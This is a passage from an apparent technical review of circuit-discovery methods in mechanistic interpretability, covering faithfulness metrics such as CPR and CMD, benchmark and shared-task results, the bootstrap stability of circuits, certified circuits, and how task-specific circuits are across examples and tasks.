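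To avoid judging a method by one arbitrary circuit size, Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. They draw a curve through the results and calculate two areas:

CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) = area under the faithfulness curve

CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) = area between the faithfulness curve and 1

Circuits that promote the right answer get a high CPR, even if they exaggerate the model's preference for it. A CMD of 0 means that circuits of every size match the model. Suppose faithfulness is 0.5 for circuits with up to half of the edges and 1.5 for larger ones. The CPR is 1.0 because the low and high values average out, but the CMD is 0.5 because both values are 0.5 away from 1.

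The horizontal axis is the share of edges in the circuit, so circuits with at least a fifth of the edges determine most of both scores. If circuits recovered nothing up to 2% of the edges and everything from 5% up, the CMD would still be only about 0.03. So a low CMD does not show that a very small circuit is faithful.

The table gives the CMD for several methods, all with matched counterfactuals as the replacement. Dashes mark combinations for which exact patching would have taken too long.

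| Scoring method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | ARC easy, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edge scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
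| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients for nodes | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.67 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average on both CMD and CPR. Exact patching was worse than its approximations on Qwen-2.5. Part of the reason may be that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it was slow. Exact patching also measures each edge separately, so it can mispredict what happens when many edges change together. However, a method that learns which edges to keep, and so takes many into account at once, did not come first either.

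Integrated gradients was also the best node method on most tasks, but node circuits had much higher CMDs than edge circuits. The benchmark counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, so a node circuit reaches the edge limit with few nodes. Edge circuits had a less consistent advantage on CPR. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, integrated gradients for nodes had a CPR of 1.87, against 1.05 for EAP-IG with blended inputs.

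EAP with matched counterfactuals usually beat versions that used mean or optimal ablation. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the benchmark also ablates with matched counterfactuals. The result therefore doesn't show that matched counterfactuals are the best replacement in general. They also trained a model to use a known circuit for indirect objects and checked whether each method ranked the true edges above the others. EAP-IG with blended activations had the highest AUROC, 0.81. Exact patching had an AUROC of 0.28, below the 0.44 for random scores.

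### The 2025 shared task

Later in 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop invited researchers to improve on these results. Three teams submitted eight methods in total to the circuit track. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods on the hidden test sets.

Philipp Mondorf's team combined several scoring methods, a strategy called ensembling. Their best version averaged the edge scores from EAP, both types of EAP-IG, and edge pruning. Edge pruning is a slower method that learns which edges to keep, and the team started it from EAP-IG scores. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the ensemble raised the CPR to 2.43, from 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5, the CPR rose only from 1.16 to 1.19, but the CMD halved from 0.08 to 0.04.

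Yaniv Nikankin's team noticed that some edges have positive scores on one sample of prompts and negative scores on another, so they drew repeated samples from the training data and discarded edges whose sign was unstable. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and filled the rest by absolute score. They replaced the usual greedy selection of edges with an optimisation over the whole circuit.

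In several cases, this combination matched or slightly improved on the best CMD of the earlier methods, including 0.01 on indirect objects in Qwen-2.5 and 0.03 on easy ARC questions in Gemma-2. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, its CMD was 0.45, far worse than EAP's 0.09. Arad and colleagues suggest that removing unstable edges makes circuits behave more like the full model, but the entry combined three changes, so its results don't isolate the effect of removing those edges.

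The third team, led by Nicolò Brunello, scored whole paths from the input to the output. Their method worked well on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.02, but poorly in Qwen-2.5, with a CMD of 0.57. Arad and colleagues found no overall winner and did not compare the methods' running times. Earlier methods already had a CMD close to 0 on several tasks, which left little room for improvement. A method with a CPR of 2.43 finds circuits that greatly exaggerate the model's preference. The organisers kept the leaderboard open to further entries.

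### Faithfulness on a single prompt

Even a circuit that is faithful on average can have an extreme score on one prompt. Miller and colleagues found individual values in the tens of thousands of percent for the indirect object circuit. They took the wide spread as a sign that the circuit partly balances errors in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues, in their 2026 analysis, attribute most of the extreme values to the ratio itself. They measure two errors:

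unfaithfulness = |1 − circuit's effect / full model's effect|

unnormalised gap = |circuit's effect − full model's effect|

An effect here is the change in the output measure between the corrupted and the clean prompt. The ratio explodes when the full model's effect is close to zero, as in this invented example:

| | Full model's effect | Circuit's effect | Unfaithfulness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
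| Prompt 1 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Prompt 2 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The circuit's error is larger on prompt 2, but its unfaithfulness there is 80 times lower. A few prompts like prompt 1 can dominate an average of ratios, as with normalised importance scores. This is one reason the order of averaging and dividing mattered so much in Miller and colleagues' tests.

Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement. They built a separate circuit of edges for each prompt, so averaging scores over prompts could not explain a poor result. One prompt had an unfaithfulness of about 20 at a circuit size that worked well for most others. Its unfaithfulness was 0.27 with 31 edges but rose to around 80 in some larger circuits. To smooth out these jumps, they scored each size by the highest unfaithfulness at that size or any larger one. Across prompts, unfaithfulness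 was highest where the full model's effect was small, but the gap tended to grow with the effect.

The small denominator is only part of the explanation. Edge scores are also less concentrated on prompts with a weak effect, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of the total. For example, if the absolute scores on a weak prompt add up to 1 inside the circuit and 1 outside it, the circuit holds 50% of the total. If they add up to 6 inside and 1.5 outside on a strong prompt, it holds 80%. As the model's effect grows, the contributions of its most important edges grow much more than those of the rest, which Wu and colleagues call selective contribution scaling. The correlations held in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on three tasks.

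This makes a huge ratio on one prompt weak evidence against a circuit, and a researcher should report the gap alongside the ratio. Dividing by the size of the model's effect doesn't explain the failures that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found, because they measured KL divergence, which doesn't involve that division.

### Localisation and editing

Researchers can also check a score by testing whether it predicts where a permanent change to the model works best. Kevin Meng and colleagues had used causal tracing to choose the layers for ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing the weights of one MLP block. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this choice in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly. One edit changed the model's output to say that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden.

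For each fact and layer, they compared two numbers. The tracing score was a normalised denoising score: the share of the right answer's probability that returned when they restored the clean MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers on a prompt with a noisy subject. The edit's success was:

rewrite score = (probability of the new answer after the edit − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

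If the edit raises the new answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.95, the score is 0.93 / 0.98 = 0.95.

At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between the tracing score and the rewrite score was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing score raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside the layers that editing methods normally change, yet the edits still worked.

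ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for the tracing score to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these experiments, the tracing score explained at most a further 3.2% of the variance. It was most predictive when the edit had to produce the right answer from the same kind of noisy prompt that causal tracing uses.

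Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers add to the residual stream. Causal tracing shows where the model carries a fact, while an edit only has to be made somewhere it can change the answer. A successful edit is therefore not good evidence that the edited component originally produced the behaviour, and a tracing result isn't invalid just because it fails to predict which edits work.

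*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) disputes the broader conclusion that localisation is useless for editing. It reports that edits were more robust when they targeted the components that first supply a fact. Methods that favoured components with large direct effects on the logits often changed only how the model turned the fact into an answer. The fact could then still be brought out by another question format or restored by further training. This is compatible with Hase and colleagues' main result, since edits in many layers can succeed on the original prompt even if edits in only a few layers last.

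## How scores and circuits change when the inputs are resampled

Researchers average a component's score over the prompts they have, and another set of prompts for the same task would give a somewhat different average. The difference matters most when they build a circuit, because a small shift in the scores can change which edges they keep.

### An importance score as an estimate

The average score over every prompt that a task could produce is usually out of reach, so a researcher estimates it from a sample of n prompts. If the prompts are independent, the estimate varies from sample to sample with this standard deviation, called the standard error:

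standard error = standard deviation of the scores across prompts / √n

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. It measures variability relative to the size of the mean, so edges with large and small scores can be compared. An edge with a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a coefficient of variation of 0.5. The average of its score over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.05, or 5% of the mean.

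Scores can vary because the model uses an edge more on some prompts than on others. An edge that scores 2 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest has a coefficient of variation of 1, even if every measurement is exact. Using more prompts makes the average more precise but doesn't remove this variation between prompts.

Gradient methods add approximation error. The part of this error that varies from prompt to prompt averages out in a large sample, but the part that is the same on every prompt remains. For example, if a method misses a saturated component on every prompt, resampling the prompts won't reveal the mistake, so the result can be stable and still be wrong.

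Even without approximation error, two samples of inputs can produce different circuits because a cut-off decides which edges are included. A small change in an edge's score can add or remove the edge if the score is close to the cut-off.

### Variation in exact and estimated scores

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Peyrard and Portet, 2025) compared exact edge scores with EAP estimates on individual greater-than prompts in GPT-2 small. The exact scores often had a coefficient of variation near 0.5, so an edge's effect depended considerably on the prompt pair. The coefficient was often above 1 for the EAP estimates. On indirect object prompts, the estimates also varied more relative to their means than the exact scores did.

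Méloux and colleagues attribute the increase to approximation noise. However, EAP generally lowered both the mean and the standard deviation, so its scores varied less in absolute terms. For example, suppose an edge has an exact mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while its EAP estimates have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.36. The coefficient of variation rises from 0.5 to 1.2 because the mean shrinks proportionally more than the standard deviation.

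A coefficient of variation above 1 makes a score from one prompt unreliable, but an average over many prompts can still be precise. With a coefficient of 1.2 and 100 independent prompts, the standard error is 12% of the mean. That is precise enough to distinguish a strong edge from an irrelevant one, but often not to rank two edges with similar scores.

### How a cut-off magnifies small differences

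Suppose a circuit has room for one more edge, and the two candidates have true average scores of 1.00 and 1.05. Each edge's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, and the researcher uses 100 independent prompts, so each average has a standard error of 0.05. If the two edges' scores are independent, the difference between their averages has a standard error of √2 × 0.05 = 0.071. The true difference of 0.05 is 0.71 standard errors, so the weaker edge has the higher average in about 24% of samples.

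Lowering that share to 5% would take about 540 prompts, and to 1% about 1,080. Swaps are rarer if the two scores tend to rise and fall together. If their correlation were 0.5, 100 prompts would give the wrong order in about 16% of samples.

The Jaccard index makes such swaps look larger, because each one removes an edge from the overlap and adds an edge to the union. Two circuits of 20 edges that share 14 contain 26 distinct edges in total, so their Jaccard index is 14/26 = 0.54, although each contains 70% of the other's edges.

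Dropping one edge can also remove others, because the usual selection procedure for EAP-IG discards any part of the circuit that no longer connects to the rest. If a component has only one outgoing edge in the circuit, dropping that edge also removes every edge that leads into the component.

### Circuits from resampled data

To see how whole circuits vary, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap, a standard method for estimating sampling error from a single dataset. They drew prompts at random from the original dataset with replacement, so some occurred several times and others not at all. They ran EAP-IG on each resampled dataset and calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of resulting circuits. They also repeated the analysis with newly generated datasets and with paraphrased prompts.

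To build each circuit, they began with the 30 edges that had the highest absolute scores. If these did not connect the input to the output, they added more edges, up to a limit of 2,000. The table gives the mean Jaccard index in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the version of the Llama model trained to follow instructions:

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
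| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Subject–verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
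| Subject–verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Mean | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The means cover different sets of experiments because subject–verb agreement had no paraphrases. On the five rows with all three results, the means are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. The perfect score for GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement is uninformative because that circuit had only one edge.

Surprisingly, the bootstrap gave less overlap than new datasets. Averages from bootstrap samples of n prompts should vary about as much as averages from n new prompts, so the two columns should be similar if the datasets have the same size and source. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than the choice of individual edges is to sampling noise.

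Another possible explanation is that the bootstrap and the new datasets used different kinds of prompts, since the researchers had both an existing dataset and a prompt generator for the indirect-object task. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model make different predictions. On this task in Llama-3.2-1B, it was 66% with the bootstrap but 15% with new datasets, a gap too large for resampling alone to explain. The comparison therefore doesn't show that circuits are more stable on new data than on resampled data.

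Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits are less stable in larger models. The bootstrap results support this, with a mean index on indirect objects of 0.67 in GPT-2 small and 0.39 in Llama-3.2-1B. With new datasets, however, it was 0.88 and 0.86. The bootstrap circuits in the Llama models also disagreed with the full model on about two thirds of the indirect object prompts, compared with 11% in GPT-2 small. The instability of these circuits is therefore weak evidence of how stable a faithful circuit in a larger model would be.

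In GPT-2 small, the Jaccard indices sometimes clustered around several values. This could mean that several distinct circuits fit the data about equally well, a problem known as non-identifiability, or that a few borderline edges enter and leave the circuit together.

All these experiments scored edges with methods from the EAP family, in models with at most about a billion parameters, on three tasks with simple rules. The exact scores covered only GPT-2 small on two of the tasks. Méloux and colleagues argue that other methods face the same problem if they average scores over a finite dataset and then apply a cut-off. Larger circuits can vary too. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments on repeated text, pairs of circuits with 400–3,600 edges had Jaccard indices between 0.37 and 0.79, though some pairs came from words of different frequency.

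Using more data reduces the variation, at least in vision models. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) repeatedly searched for circuits that recognise particular classes of image in vision transformers. The circuits became steadily more stable as the dataset grew, and edges that start at attention heads were the least stable.

### Sensitivity to the settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the dataset fixed and changed the method's settings. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they tried seven combinations of scoring method, replacement activation and rule for combining scores. They then compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven. The numbers of shared edges in this table follow from the reported sizes and Jaccard indices:

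| Task | Settings | Edges | Shared with the typical circuit | Jaccard index | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | EAP-IG, sum of scores, mean activation (typical) | 28 | 28 | 1.000 | 19% |
| Greater-than | EAP-IG, sum of scores, corrupted activation | 16 | 16 | 0.571 | 20% |
| Greater-than | EAP-IG, median score, corrupted activation | 10 | 3 | 0.086 | 20% |
| Indirect object | EAP-IG, median score, corrupted activation (typical) | 6 | 6 | 1.000 | 69% |
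| Indirect object | Gradients from the clean and corrupted prompts only, sum of scores | 9 | 1 | 0.071 | 69% |

Two of these circuits are almost disjoint from the typical one. But the 16-edge circuit lies entirely inside the 28-edge one, and its Jaccard index is only 0.571 because the sizes differ. In Llama-3.2-1B, one setting produced a 448-edge circuit that contained all seven edges of the typical circuit, yet its Jaccard index was 0.016. A low index can mean that two methods disagree about which edges matter, or only about how many to keep.

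On the indirect-object task, five circuits in the instruction-trained model, with between 3 and 12 edges, all had an error of 69%, and their average KL divergences from the full model matched to two digits. With so few edges intact, these circuits may all behave much like a fully corrupted model. If so, the low overlap shows that the settings affect which edges are selected, but not that several different circuits can each do the task.

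The circuit also changes with how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts for GPT-2 small by adding random noise to the token embeddings, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. The Jaccard index varied most, relative to its mean, at a strength of about 0.2. The researchers point out that each strength tests which edges respond to a different size of change in the input.

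A low Jaccard index can still be far above chance. Two random sets of 20 edges from GPT-2 small's 32,491 would share about 0.01 edges on average. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also compares circuits with a random baseline, using circuits drawn from the model's 156 heads and MLP blocks. Circuits found with different settings scored 0.2746 on an instability measure based on the Jaccard index, while random circuits of the same size scored 0.4230. The settings have a large effect, but the circuits still contain information about the model.

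### Reporting stability

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the mean Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error across at least 100 bootstrap resamples. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the mean index is above 0.8. Two circuits of 20 edges each must share at least 18 edges to exceed 0.8, since sharing 17 gives 17/23 = 0.74.

A single threshold is hard to apply across studies. Only the one-edge circuit passed it in the bootstrap experiments, and a circuit containing the entire model would pass automatically. The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small failed with the bootstrap (0.67) but passed with new datasets (0.88). The index is more informative when a researcher reports it at several circuit sizes, alongside results for random circuits of the same sizes.

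Bootstrapping can also provide a baseline for faithfulness. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. It compares the loss of faithfulness with the variation due to resampling alone, which shows how much of the loss might be chance. In one case, the loss was 12.1 percentage points and the resampling baseline was 5.8.

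Better scores may also reduce the instability at its source, as conductance often did in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

### Filtering edges by their sign

The sign filter from the 2025 shared task uses the bootstrap to decide which edges to keep. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, found that 9.1% of edges changed sign across ten samples in GPT-2 small on indirect objects, and 6.5% did in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. Their filter keeps an edge only if this interval lies entirely on one side of a threshold:

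mean of the bootstrap scores ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the bootstrap scores / √(number of resamples)

This interval is narrower than it should be. Each bootstrap score is an average over a resampled dataset, so the standard deviation of these scores already estimates the standard error. Dividing it by √10 estimates how precisely ten resamples determine the mean bootstrap score. Suppose an edge's bootstrap scores have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The filter's interval runs from about 0.008 to 0.032, so the edge passes a threshold of zero, even though about 16% of resamples would give it a negative score if the scores follow a normal distribution. More resamples would narrow the interval further without adding any new data.

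In Nikankin and colleagues' validation tests, the filter raised the CPR, which is higher when a circuit promotes the right answer, in all six combinations of model and task. However, the CMD, which measures distance from the full model's behaviour, got worse in four of the six. On the indirect-object task in Qwen-2.5, it rose from 0.03 to 0.28. They therefore used the filter only in their entry for CPR. They did not measure whether filtering made circuits from different samples overlap more, so their results don't show whether it makes circuits more stable.

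### Certified Circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, go further and try to guarantee that small changes to the dataset will not alter the circuit. Their procedure can use any method of finding circuits:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability p, and find a circuit from the examples that remain.
2. Repeat this many times (1,000 in their experiments) and count how often each component or edge appears.
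3. Include an edge if the evidence shows that it appears in more than a share t of such runs, and exclude it if it is absent from more than a share t.
4. Abstain on all other edges, which also leaves them out of the circuit.

The guarantee covers any combination of up to r added, deleted or replaced examples:

r = ln(1.5 − t) / ln(p), rounded down

An edited example affects only the runs that keep it. With p = 0.6, one replaced image can affect at most 40% of the runs. A neuron that appeared in more than 95% of runs before the edit must still appear in more than 55% afterwards. Two replaced images could affect 64% of the runs and overturn the majority, so r is 1.

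Anani and colleagues prove that most runs would still give the same decision to include or exclude a component. Their theorem, as stated, makes the stronger claim that the procedure's decision stays the same. In the example, the neuron's share could fall from 95% to 56%, and the procedure would then abstain and leave the neuron out. The proof rules out a switch from inclusion to exclusion, but not a switch to abstention.

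Most of the evidence on stability comes from vision models. Anani and colleagues repeated the procedure with 40 random seeds for each of 100 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The circuits had a mean Jaccard index of 0.973. Every repetition used the same images and changed only the random deletions, so the figure shows that 1,000 runs are enough to make the votes stable. It doesn't measure how much the circuits would change with new images. In a harder test, the researchers searched for circuits again using other image collections, and certified circuits usually overlapped more than ordinary ones.

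Certification also did better than keeping every neuron that appeared in more than half of the runs, so the strict threshold helps beyond the effect of averaging. The researchers saved and reused each image's scores, so 1,000 runs took only about 2.4 times as long as one.

They also applied the procedure to EAP-IG edges in GPT-2 small. On the indirect-object task, a harder version of it, and the greater-than task, the certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with 58%, 38% and 75% fewer edges, respectively. This comparison favours certification, because they tried nine combinations of t and p and, when several were equally accurate, reported the one with the smallest circuit. They did not measure how much the language circuits overlapped between samples.

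The guarantees for the language circuits cover up to 59 edits, but they depend on deleting nearly all the data. Each dataset had 100 prompts, and most of the reported settings deleted each prompt with a probability of 99%. Runs therefore kept one prompt on average, and about 37% of them would keep none. The guarantee is large because most runs include none of the edited prompts, so it gives little information about a circuit found from all 100.

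### Looking for a stable core

The Jaccard index gives every edge equal weight, so it cannot distinguish a change in the most important edge from a change in one that barely made the cut. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core surrounded by edges that come and go. One possibility is:

weighted Jaccard index = sum over edges of the smaller absolute score / sum over edges of the larger absolute score

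An edge outside a circuit gets a score of 0 for that circuit. Suppose that in the two 20-edge circuits that share 14 edges, each shared edge scores 1.0 in both circuits and each of the other 12 edges scores 0.1 in its own circuit. The weighted index is then 14 / (14 + 12 × 0.1) = 0.92, while the ordinary index is 0.54. If all the edges had equal scores, both indices would be 0.54.

There is some evidence that circuits found under different settings share a core of edges. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, their 330 circuits together used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. Of these, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits. Four appeared in more than 80%, according to their list of the most common edges (a figure caption gives seven). The most common edge, from the MLP block of layer 10 to the logits, appeared in 91.5%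 of the circuits, and the edge from head 9.9 to the logits appeared in 83.9%.

*CIRCUS* (2026) finds circuits with many different settings and uses such frequencies to sort the edges into a core, a contingent group that depends on the settings, and noise. The sorting depends on which settings the researcher includes. The experiments covered only models with 1–2 billion parameters and short factual prompts.

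Frequency alone doesn't show that the core produces the behaviour. If two edges can replace each other and the search usually keeps only one, each may appear in about half of the circuits. A rule that keeps only the most frequent edges would drop both, even though the model needs at least one. Other edges may appear in every circuit because the model uses them for almost any text. A researcher can test a proposed core by keeping only its edges intact and measuring faithfulness on new prompts, and by checking whether the same edges appear in circuits for unrelated tasks.

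## Whether the same components matter across examples, phrasings and tasks

A faithful circuit can reproduce a behaviour on average even if the model uses different components for different prompts. It can also consist largely of components that the model needs for every task. Li and Subramani therefore also test whether circuits are consistent and specific. A circuit is consistent if the same components recur across examples of the task, and specific if those components matter more for this task than for others.

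### Consistency without specificity

An MLP block that every task needs is consistent but not specific. Suppose a model completes sentences with names and also adds numbers. An early MLP block converts all tokens into a form that later layers can use, head A moves names between positions, and neuron B responds to one particular name. These are invented results:

| Component | Share of name prompts whose circuit contains it | Fall in accuracy on names if ablated | Fall in accuracy on addition if ablated |
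|---|---|---|---|
| MLP block | 100% | 70 points | 70 points |
| Head A | 95% | 40 points | 1 point |
| Neuron B | 2% | 1 point | 0 points |

The block belongs in the circuit for names because the model fails at that task without it. But the model also fails at addition without it, so we can't use its high score to explain how the model chooses a name. Neuron B affects only the names task, but it matters on very few of the prompts. Only head A matters consistently across prompts and specifically for names.

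In 2024 Jack Merullo and colleagues found that the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 medium shared 78% of its attention heads with a circuit for a task about coloured objects. They took this as evidence that the two tasks use the same algorithm. Li and Subramani point out that the model might need the shared heads for any task, and that comparing unrelated tasks would show whether it does.

### Measuring reuse and specificity

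The current version of their paper covers six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about colours, and the easy and hard ARC science questions. The five models come from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and have 2 to 4 billion parameters. Li and Subramani score nodes, which are either heads and MLP blocks or individual MLP neurons. For each task, they take these steps:

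1. Score every node on each of 1,000 examples with EAP-IG or RelP, and keep the top 10% as that example's circuit.
2. Put a node in the task circuit if it occurs in at least half of the example circuits.
3. Calculate how much of each example circuit the task circuit covers.
4. Zero-ablate the task circuit and measure the accuracy on 200 new examples.

The third step gives the reuse measure:

reuse = average over examples of (nodes in both the example circuit and the task circuit / nodes in the example circuit)

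If three example circuits are {M, A, B}, {M, A, C} and {M, D, E}, the task circuit is {M, A}, the nodes that occur in at least half of them. It covers two thirds of each of the first two circuits and one third of the last, so reuse, the average coverage, is 0.56. If the example circuits were random, each node would occur in about 10% of them, so no node would reach half and reuse would be 0.

Two further measures come from the ablations. Necessity compares the task circuit with a random control, an equally large set of nodes from the rest of the model, meant to have the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. The specificity gap compares it with the circuits of the other five tasks:

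necessity = (accuracy without the control − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

specificity gap = fall in accuracy without the task's own circuit − average fall without another task's circuit

The table gives the median reuse and the averages of the other measures over all models and tasks. The mean ablations replaced each activation with its average over the target task's corrupted prompts.

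| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity, zero ablation | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Necessity, mean ablation | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation | 1.6 points | 6.9 points | 36.1 points | 30.7 points |

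Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks are consistent across examples but hardly specific to a task. In circuits found with EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit lowers accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's. Neuron circuits are specific to their task, but only a tiny part of each example's circuit recurs across examples. Ablating those recurring neurons still lowers accuracy much more than ablating the control, except on the indirect-object task, where ablating the neuron circuit leaves accuracy unchanged.

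The scoring method can affect which components are in a circuit more than the task does. At the level of heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an index of 0.23. At the level of neurons, the two methods' circuits had an index of 0.16.

Reuse can be high even when a model can't do the task. Li and Subramani also followed a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, through training, using a stricter rule that a node must occur in 95% of the example circuits. Reuse was highest, at 44–67%, in the first 32 billion tokens of training and then declined. For most of that training, the model's accuracy on addition, ARC and multiple-choice questions was close to chance.

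### How much of this comes from the MLP blocks

EAP-IG ranks MLP blocks far above most heads. In Gemma-2-2B, the average example circuit contains 20 to 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, depending on the task. Any two example circuits must therefore overlap heavily, which accounts for much of the consistency in this model.

The large number of MLP blocks also weakens the comparison with random controls. The addition circuit in Gemma-2-2B has 24 nodes, all MLP blocks, so only two blocks remain for a control that should contain 24. In such cases, high necessity may show only that MLP blocks matter more than heads.

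The specificity gap has a similar problem. Removing nearly every MLP block will probably break a model whichever task the list of blocks came from, so all the circuits look equally damaging to remove. Several results fit this explanation. In the Gemma models, RelP's circuits contain far fewer MLP blocks than EAP-IG's and have a specificity gap of about 13 points, compared with about 1 for EAP-IG's. The addition circuit is specific in most of the models when the example circuits contain only 1% of the nodes. The gap for neuron circuits shrinks from 29.4 to 18.1 points when the example circuits grow from 10% to 30% of the neurons. The contrast between blocks and neurons therefore partly reflects how much of the model each ablation removes.

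The amount removed is probably not the whole explanation, because smaller sets of nodes were usually not task-specific either. Li and Subramani compared pairs of tasks, separating the nodes shared by both circuits from those found in only one. They required each node to occur in every example's circuit, which made the sets smaller. Ablating the shared nodes did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the nodes found only in one task's circuit usually damaged other tasks at least as much as that task. The exception was addition, where ablating these nodes removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and only 25% on the other tasks.

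In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three heads belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. One head sent 76% of its attention from the last position to the start-of-text marker, which carries no information about the question. Another sent 74% to the body of the prompt, and much of this went to the content relevant to the task, such as the names in the indirect object prompts (47%) and the digits in addition (34%). This second head seems to do a general job that several tasks share, so it belongs in each circuit even though it isn't specific to any of them.

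### Choosing the size of a node

Two tasks can use different neurons or features within the same MLP block. A researcher who scores the whole block sees one shared component, while one who scores neurons sees two different sets. Learned features might seem a good compromise, since each should represent a concept that recurs across examples. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma-2-2B with EAP-IG and published sparse autoencoders:

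| Node | Average size of task circuit | Reuse | Specificity gap, as a share of intact accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head or MLP block | About 24 | 91–100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| Neuron | 2,242 | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| Feature | 226 | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

Feature circuits were a tenth the size of neuron circuits and equally specific, but only slightly more consistent. Most of the gain came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. The comparison is also inexact, because each example's feature circuit contained 10% of the features that differed between its clean and corrupted prompts, not 10% of all features. Autoencoders with four times as many features gave similar reuse on two of the three tasks tested and slightly lower reuse on the third, addition.

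Selecting only features that recur across examples can miss the ones that determine the answer, as in the indirect object task. Ablating the 256 features in that task's circuit left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's own top features instead lowered the log probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which reduces the probability by a factor of at least 160,000. The researchers conclude that the shared features encode the sentence frame, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

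No node size gives both properties in these experiments. Heads and MLP blocks are suitable for finding which large parts of the model a task depends on. A researcher who wants to change one behaviour without affecting others needs smaller nodes, and has to check that those nodes matter on new examples. The results cover models with at most 4 billion parameters and tasks with short answers.

### Phrasing and the choice of circuit

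The template a prompt is written from can also determine which edges a model uses. For each of three tasks (subject–verb agreement, indirect objects and greater-than), Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts written from different templates and used conductance to find a separate circuit of edges for each prompt. They did this in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M and compared every pair of circuits.

Wu and colleagues report that circuits depended on the template in both models and on all three tasks they tested. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. The evidence is weaker for indirect objects in GPT-2 small, because even the largest circuits they tried, with 6,000 edges, did not reach their target for faithfulness.

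A circuit from one template can also fail on another. They tested this with two prompts:

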